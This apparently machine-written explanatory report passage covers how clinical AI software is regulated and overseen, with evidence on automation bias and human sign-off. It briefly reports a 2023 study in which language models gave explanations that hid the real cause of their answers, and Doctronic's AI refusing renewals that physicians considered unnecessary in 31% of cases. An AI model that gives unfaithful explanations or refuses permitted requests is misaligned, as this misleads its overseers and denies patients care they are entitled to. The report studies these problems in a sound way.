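The CT reader is regulated as a device because of its input, so its manufacturer could not avoid regulation by explaining the results better. The sepsis alert is a device, even if it uses only facts from the medical record, because it raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition and the doctor has to act quickly. It would still be a device if its decision logic were five fixed rules simple enough for any nurse to memorize.

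A product that fails the test can still be sold, but device law applies and the manufacturer usually has to obtain authorisation, as the makers of Viz.AI Contact and Fibresolve did. The manufacturer itself judges whether its product meets the criteria, and if it does, no FDA reviewer examines the evidence before hospitals start using the software. A guideline tool outside device regulation may therefore have weaker evidence behind it than software that reads CT scans, and a hospital that buys such a tool has to assess the validation results itself.

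### Designing for review and sign-off

In the invented hospital example, the dose and a weight of 154 kilograms would look plausible if the screen showed nothing else. If it also showed the sentence from the note, with "154 lb" highlighted, the pharmacist could see the mistake in seconds.

The screen should also show the limits of the rule. If the dose rule applies only to adults who are not on dialysis, the software could print that condition beside the result, but blocking the calculation for anyone else would be safer. The pharmacist needs to see the rule itself and the date of the guideline it came from.

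Sign-off means nothing takes effect until a named professional confirms it. In several examples of acceptable single recommendations, the FDA describes output that a professional should review, revise and finalise. An editable draft fits this description better than a button marked "accept". The system should store what the professional saw when she signed, because a later update might display the same case differently.

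Overriding the software should take no more effort than accepting its answer. A short reason for each override is useful to the hospital. For example, if pharmacists correct the weights of 20 patients from one clinic in a week, the hospital can find out that the clinic has started recording weights in pounds. But a long compulsory form would discourage pharmacists from making corrections.

These features make review possible, but a signature proves only that somebody signed, and experiments have found that clinicians often accept wrong suggestions.

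### Can a clinician review a neural network?

A recommendation from a written rule is based on the rule and the facts it used, and a pharmacist can check both with a calculator. Clinicians cannot follow a neural network's calculation this way, and the FDA does not expect them to. The FDA recommends that manufacturers disclose the method, data, test results and key variables, which they can do for a neural network.

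This allows a weaker kind of review. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 30% risk of returning to hospital within a month. The doctor may learn that the model performed well on similar patients and that two earlier admissions influenced the estimate most. She can judge whether to trust the model in general, but she cannot tell whether it assessed this patient correctly.

Methods meant to show a network's reasons do not reliably do so. Saliency maps, for example, are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers. Some widely used methods still produced similar maps, so those maps could not have explained what the networks had learned.

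A language model can give a fluent explanation of its answer that leaves out the real cause. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models' explanations may leave out less, but a doctor still has no way to compare an explanation with the calculation that produced the answer.

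A clinician can often check a recommendation without understanding the model. If a language model recommends a drug and quotes a guideline, she can open the guideline, confirm the quotation and see whether her patient meets the conditions. Her decision then rests on the guideline, so it doesn't matter how the model found it. This seems the best reading of the fourth criterion for language models, and it fits the FDA's examples of tools that match patients to guidelines or published research.

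A doctor who reads only the quoted passage will miss an exception two pages later, and she cannot evaluate a treatment that the model left off its list. Images are harder to check because there is no document to cite. A radiologist can look at the area that the software marked and judge it herself, but a family doctor usually cannot do the same with a photograph of a retina. Whether users can review the output therefore depends on their training as well as on the model.

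### Human oversight in Europe

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

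Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a clinician to approve every result. Legislators wrote an explicit rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, under which at least two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. No such rule applies to medical devices, so software that reports X-rays on its own could comply if radiologists monitor it and can switch it off.

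The EU AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess it, which is the case for the vast majority of these devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Industry associations lobbied to have the AI requirements handled through device law alone. Legislators refused, but they did narrow the definition of a safety component. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that an AI function that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically count as one if its failure poses no risk to health or safety.

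None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. An amending regulation postponed them by a year. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products. The duties could change again before then, because the European Commission's proposed revision of device law would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

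### Eye screening and chest X-rays

Some authorised systems, such as the diabetic eye screening software IDx-DR, give a result that no clinician has reviewed. Family doctors' practices and similar clinics may use IDx-DR to screen adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. If it detects more than mild disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient returns for another test in 12 months. IDx-DR cannot prescribe treatment, and a negative result does not rule out other eye diseases.

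The trial that supported its authorisation enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The software detected about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and cleared about 91% of the others. It missed roughly one case in eight. That is easier to accept when the disease usually progresses slowly and the programme tests people every year. The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the software's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. The doctor remains responsible for using the test on suitable patients and for following up the result.

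The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, software that reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink may issue a final report only when it is highly confident that an X-ray shows no abnormality. A radiologist reads all the others, so the software never diagnoses a disease by itself.

In a 2023 Danish study, Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It identified 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal, which would have spared radiologists about 8% of their total reading. The saving might be greater at a clinic with healthier patients. ChestLink also classed ten of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as normal, one of them with a critical finding, so about one in 13 of its automatic reports was wrong. The radiologists' original reports had missed a much larger share of the abnormalities.

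Nobody signs a ChestLink report as its reader, so responsibility for a missed tumour is less clear than usual. The manufacturer may be liable for a defective product, and the hospital for how it installed and monitored the software. The EU's revised product liability directive expressly covers software, but it applies only to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. National medical negligence law covers much of the rest.

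### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah allows AI to go further than screening. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company and its regulator to set aside particular state rules for a limited time. Doctronic was the first company to use such an agreement for prescriptions. It signed in October 2025 and launched its service in January 2026.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that about 190 drugs are eligible for renewal and that each renewal costs the patient $4.

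The patient first proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The software matches the name and drug, checks a national prescription database for anything more recent, and asks about her medical history. If it finds no problem, it can authorise the renewal and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor.

Doctronic's system gains autonomy in stages. The company's physicians approve the first 250 requests in each group of drugs before a prescription goes to a pharmacy, and review the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone except when its rules require a clinician. Originally, 250 renewals across all drugs would have been enough to leave the first stage, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

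The change to separate groups matters because errors with one kind of drug could go unnoticed in an overall average. The number of renewals is still modest. By the formula for failure-free testing, 250 renewals without a serious error would rule out an error rate above about 1.8% at 99% confidence, and 1,250 would rule out one above about 0.4%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, which raised the share of recommendations supported by at least one physician to 97%. The company has publicly cited 97% agreement with doctors, but 91% is the fairer measure, because seeking a second opinion only on disagreements can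 raise the score but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

Most errors in these data were on the side of caution. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The pilot is an exception to keeping AI out of decisions, but it provides little evidence about logic that changes itself, because people would make that change.

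Doctronic has so far automated fewer renewals than you might expect from its agreement rates. Nonalgorithmic cites state data, published by the broadcaster KUER, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests (about a quarter) between January and September. The 72% probably excludes many requests that ended before the AI could make a recommendation.

Doctors object that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, quotes Alan Smith, who heads the state's medical licensing board. Smith often finds that patients' circumstances have changed after six months, and says blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to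 the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state continued the pilot but has since removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

A patient harmed by a wrong renewal keeps her usual legal remedies against the company. The AI office says companies must carry malpractice insurance for AI-related risks or self-insure. It also says that a licensed physician is named on every prescription and is accountable, and that licensing standards are unchanged.

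The Doctronic agreement is less reassuring, because the state promises not to take licensing action against a physician who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but the regulator has given up its own means of holding the physician to account for those renewals. Under this agreement, the state protects the physician from discipline and leaves the company open to claims from patients, whereas Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argues that clinicians carry the liability while AI companies try to avoid it.

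In a later pilot, Legion Health's AI renews maintenance drugs for psychiatric conditions, except controlled substances. In September 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI can diagnose acne and issue the first prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

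Nolla's AI can choose only from treatments that people approved in advance. All of them are creams or similar skin products, and fixed rules exclude minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. These limits resemble the guard around a weakly assured component. The learned model still makes the choice within them, so a wrong diagnosis would lead to the wrong treatment from the approved list.

Utah can waive only its own rules, so neither company's agreement settles whether its software needs FDA authorisation. Doctronic considers its service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Under the four criteria, both products look like devices. Doctronic's software authorises a renewal instead of recommending one to a professional, and Nolla's software analyses photographs of patients' faces. As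 of July 2026, the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot and had indicated it would take a hands-off approach.

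## Whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes

During the first stage of the Utah pilots, a physician approves each of the AI's prescriptions before it takes effect. This protects patients only if the physician notices when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested such review by giving clinicians software that makes mistakes, often planted ones, and counting how many the clinicians accept.

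These experiments are relevant to the claim that AI stays out of the decision, because a doctor who accepts every suggestion is in practice leaving the diagnosis to the software, even if the law treats it as hers. None of the experiments tested a model that learned during use, so they provide no evidence on whether decision logic should be allowed to change itself while in use.

### What counts as automation bias

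Automation bias, or accepting a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can lead a radiologist to agree with a false finding or to overlook a tumour because the software did not mark it.

A doctor shows automation bias when she accepts a program's suggestion despite having evidence against it, or without looking for such evidence when she easily could have. Relying on good software is not a bias in itself. If the program is right in 95% of cases and she is right in 80%, and she cannot tell from a case which of them is right, her best policy is to agree with the program, even though she will then be wrong in 5% of cases.

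Loss of skill is a decline in what the doctor can do without the software. In nominal review, the doctor approves results without reading them, as may happen when she has 200 to sign before lunch. Teaching her to distrust the software would not help much, because the problem is her workload.

Automation bias is hard to measure because a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, counts a response as automation bias whenever a trainee gives the AI's wrong answer instead of the correct one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a simulation with 13 Spanish family doctors, suggests that this count may be too high. When the software's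 leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave a matching diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who had not seen it. Most of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway, and the 17-point difference could be chance.

Clinicians may be swayed by wrong advice from people as well as from software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

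### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

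| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures show that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but this probably happens less often in practice. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, they were wrong far more often than those of real products, and no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the gap between the columns includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

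In a 2026 experiment, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The final test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those cancers was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the software. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated on these images slightly less often when they used the software.

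False alarms had the opposite effect. On healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. In one such case, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without the software, but only two did with it. The software had scored its marks between 10 and 35 out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured the readers. A missing mark therefore harmed the readers' accuracy more than a wrong one, perhaps because a mark gives the reader something to check.

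Experience helps to varying degrees. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false marks from the software. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the software and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. This is weak evidence because each group had only three readers, and the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment still got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong.

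### Showing the model's reasons

If doctors could see why a model reached its answer, they might notice when its reasons were bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They saw some cases without AI, some with an ordinary model's predictions and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw image-based explanations that highlighted what had influenced the model.

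| | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73% | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

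Without explanations, clinicians gained 2.9 points from an ordinary prediction and lost 11.3 from a biased one. These results suggest that a model producing both kinds would do more harm than good once biased predictions exceeded 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about one in five. The exact threshold depends on the cases, but a wrong prediction can subtract several times as many points as a good one adds.

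Later work has not shown that this kind of explanation helps clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction brought accuracy to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

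### Faulty advice from language models

A language model's advice comes with fluent reasons, and a doctor may need to work through the whole case to find any error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians.

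Physicians who received the sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because these scores cover all six cases, the loss on the three cases with flawed advice may have been about twice as large. Physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

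The trial shows that flawed AI advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a course. It cannot show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison. Both groups received AI advice, so part of the difference between them comes from the help that one group got from advice without the flaws.

People seem to have trouble telling whether the software's advice has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26. Both groups gave the AI higher ratings for influence than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so feeling influenced by the AI was not a reliable sign of improvement.

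The benefit also depends on the doctor's experience. Less-experienced doctors have the most need for advice but are often less able to recognise when it is wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

### Skill after months with the software

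The main evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using software that marks suspected growths. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

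The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so the software may not have caused the drop. If it did, a fall of six percentage points in three months is alarming. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed and that it is unclear whether chance alone determined which later patients were examined without AI. The researchers adjusted for several differences but did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per patient did not change.

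Even if the effect is real, doctors may simply be looking less carefully on days without the software, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Sánchez found no other study that measured unaided performance after exposure to AI and treats the result as an early signal.

Patients may still benefit while the software is in use. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with such software and 36.7% without it. Budzyń's group suggests that some of this difference could arise because doctors get worse at working unaided after using AI, which Zhou considers hard to establish. The software made no significant difference in a three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital, and the unit stopped using it.

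If clinicians do lose skill, they will become worse at checking the software's output as well as at working without it. A doctor who can no longer find a small adenoma herself is unlikely to notice when the software misses one.

### A screening programme that worked

The strongest evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists without it. In the AI group, according to Lund University, the system used a risk score to send each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

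Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Even with these results, the readers could still have been overlooking cancers the AI had missed, as Chen's readers did. Such cancers would tend to appear later as interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

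In the final results, published in January 2026, interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93 (HealthDay, 2026). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so screening with AI met the trial's standard for being no worse. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

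This is consistent with the Nottingham experiment, because readers may accept some of the software's mistakes and still find more cancers overall if it draws their attention to enough cancers they would otherwise have missed. A hospital can infer from MASAI that this combination of readers, software and workflow performed well, but not that its own radiologists will catch the AI's errors. The trial used one AI system in one national programme. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

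### Language models in working clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, once relied on fixed decision trees to remind staff how to treat some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that such rules could not cover the variety of patients Penda's staff saw. In 2024 Penda added a language model that reviews a clinician's notes. Most of its users are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after a three-year diploma.

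In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found that the model, GPT-4o, had given potentially harmful advice in 115. The clinicians using the model followed that advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48 (42%). Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

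Clinicians also left a lot of good advice unused. Their original notes raised a safety concern in 547 consultations. The model nearly always addressed the clinical issues in the notes, but the final notes reduced the risk in only 118 of those consultations.

Penda then tested a later version in a randomised trial, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the model's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the AI group, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and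 treatment plans more highly.

Experts also examined 1,000 of the model's most urgent warnings in this trial. They considered only 42 of the warnings unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, but judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 674 of the unjustified responses were therefore to warnings the experts had not faulted. Too little trust seems to have been a bigger problem in these cases than automation bias.

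*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for the model. At two clinics in Nigeria, 21 health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, which they could revise after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated each patient, and later compared the plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which one the AI had influenced.

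The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the advice was helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. The workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

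The disagreement between the two groups of physicians is a reason to read the other studies with caution. A reviewer who sees only the notes can judge whether a plan fits what someone wrote down, but not whether the writer missed a symptom. The better-rated notes in Kenya may therefore reflect better care, better writing or both, so treatment outcomes are a safer guide.

### When the doctor lowers the score

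Some researchers argue that human sign-off can make care worse. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, prompted much of this debate. Fifty physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through written cases. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors generalized from such results in a JAMA essay. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports their argument that when AI alone is consistently better than people, human correction is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". The essay cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in the essay's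 conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

Simple arithmetic shows that the argument can be right. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrules. Sign-off raises accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

For a doctor who corrects half of the model's errors, the limits are as follows.

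| Model's error rate | Sign-off lowers accuracy if the doctor overrules more than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% of correct answers |
| 10% | 5.6% of correct answers |
| 2% | 1.0% of correct answers |

As models improve, doctors need to overrule them less often to be useful, and a doctor who almost never disagrees with the software will find it hard to stay alert for its mistakes. Accuracy is not the only measure of a doctor's contribution, however, because some errors matter more than others. A doctor who stops one fatal dose but replaces five correct recommendations with wrong but harmless ones lowers the overall accuracy and still helps her patients.

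Whether real doctors fall on the wrong side of these limits depends partly on how they use the software. The group behind the 2024 trial later tested a customised GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's and listed where they disagreed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 70 US clinicians on the same kind of written cases. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave its opinion after theirs and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from clinicians using it.

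Better workflow thus closed most of the gap but gave no clear advantage over the model alone. The trial also cannot show whether the clinicians judged the advice well. The researchers planted no errors, so a clinician could have scored highly by copying the model, which was usually right.

Written cases are easier for the model because somebody has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. In a clinic, the model often has only what a health worker thought to ask and write down. When Abaluck's group gave the model the symptoms that the physicians had recorded, its feedback improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians', so missing facts were only part of the problem.

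A model can also gather facts itself. Emanuel's essay cites 159 simulated consultations in which physicians judged Google's AMIE, a conversational medical AI, better than doctors at taking a history. But asking questions is only part of an examination, and simulated patients don't forget their medication or hide their drinking unless that is in the script. Some comparisons also handicapped the doctors, including one cited in the essay in which they had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

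Doctors have done better with AI than without it in tests using simulated conversations or specialist records. In the Spanish simulation, doctors questioned a virtual patient aloud and had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 62% without. One author works for the company that makes the assistant. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They usually noticed it, and made fewer errors with AMIE than without it. These doctors were checking statements against test results in front of them, which is easier than judging a diagnosis.

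Most of these trials used older models, such as GPT-4 in Everett's trial and GPT-4o in the Spanish system. A 2026 model would probably do better on written cases, which strengthens Emanuel's argument for tasks where the facts are complete and the answer is easy to verify. None of the trials compared a 2026 frontier model working alone against doctors using the same model on real patients, so the argument remains unproven for ordinary clinical care.

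### Remedies

After the 2023 mammogram experiment, Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the radiologists' society, that software should show the probability of each output, and that users should learn how the software produces its outputs and feel accountable for their own decisions. Researchers have since tested some of these ideas and several others.

| Remedy | Measured effect on clinicians |
|---|---|
| Signal how reliable each answer is | Scores 7.6 points higher when half the answers were wrong |
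| Clinician answers before seeing the AI's answer | No significant difference in overall score |
| Show image-based explanations | No significant recovery from a biased model |
| Train clinicians in AI | Trained clinicians still misled; no untrained group for comparison |
| Add a second reader | Part of the MASAI arrangement, but not tested separately |
| Insert test cases with known errors | Used to measure error-catching, not tested as a remedy |

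The reliability signal has the best direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical reliability rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be small.

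A signal like this works only if the checking models detect the error. The researchers had inserted the errors, so nothing in particular would have led the other models to make the same ones. A natural mistake may come from a misleading note or a gap in the medical literature that affects every model, and the light would then be green. A wrong green light could make a doctor less careful than no light. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which one helped.

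Asking doctors to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may not protect against its mistakes, even though it gives them something to compare. In Everett's trial, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored three points higher overall, which was not statistically significant, and about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was. The Nigerian health workers also wrote their own plans first, and still could not pick out the good advice.

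Everett's group found a possible reason why the order did not help. When the model gave the second opinion, it saw the clinician's answer first and tended to repeat it. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% when the model did. A fairer test would have both analyse the case separately and reveal their answers together. It would also plant errors in the model's advice, since doctors who answer first might gain less from good advice but still be better protected from bad advice.

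A second reader helps most if the software cannot mislead both readers. Of the cancers that the software missed in the Nottingham experiment, a typical reader found 71% without the software and 39% with it. If two readers' mistakes were independent, a pair working without the software would find 1 − 0.29², or about 92%, of those cancers, and a pair who both used it would find 1 − 0.61², or about 63%. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so both figures are too high, but they suggest hiding the software's marks from at least one reader.

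Even an attentive clinician may not notice that a model performs poorly overall, because she sees one patient at a time. Detecting such a failure requires an audit of outcomes. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez cites a later study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false.

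A hospital could measure how often a doctor catches the software's mistakes by adding old cases with known wrong suggestions to the doctor's review queue, then removing them before they affected anyone's care. Airport security already tests its screeners in a similar way. Software adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. About 100 test cases would measure a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. Regular tests might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, though this is still a guess.

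The result could substantially change a hospital's estimate of its own risk. In the invented dosing example, the reviewer caught half of the eight remaining errors and let four wrong doses through. A reviewer who caught only a fifth, as the inexperienced radiologists did with the wrongly labelled mammograms, would let six or seven through.

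## Aviation: assurance levels, traceability and learned components

Hospitals can use software that makes mistakes if clinicians catch enough of them. A pilot who receives a wrong instruction seconds before a possible collision has almost no time to catch it, so aviation authorities expect developers to find errors before the software is used in flight. The established method for finding these errors relies on people having written the software line by line.

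### From severity to evidence

Most developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011 that the FAA and EASA accept. Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst outcome sets the software's assurance level, which determines how thoroughly developers must test the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
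|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement and decision outcome, and each condition's separate effect on its decision |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every decision outcome |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | No requirements at all |

Developers must also trace the software in both directions. At level A, they must trace each system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the source code and tests, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement (Zietsman, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026). Code with no requirement behind it counts against the application for certification, even if it works correctly.

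Suppose the software is required to warn the crew when the cabin altitude exceeds 10,000 feet. A developer writes code that compares the altitude with this limit, and a tester tries values above and below it. If the program also contains a forgotten line that silences the warning in some situations, these tests may never run that line. The coverage measurement then reveals the untested line, and the developer has to delete it or justify it with a requirement.

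This work produces evidence that people understood what each part of the program was for and checked that it did only that. It does not produce a failure rate, and testing could not establish one as low as aviation's target.

### Full coverage from a single test

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues trained small neural networks to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One network takes three inputs, passes them through three layers of 100 nodes and scores five possible instructions. It has 21,105 adjustable numbers, but the program that runs it could fit on a page. For each node, the program multiplies the incoming values by the stored numbers, adds them up and replaces a negative total with zero.

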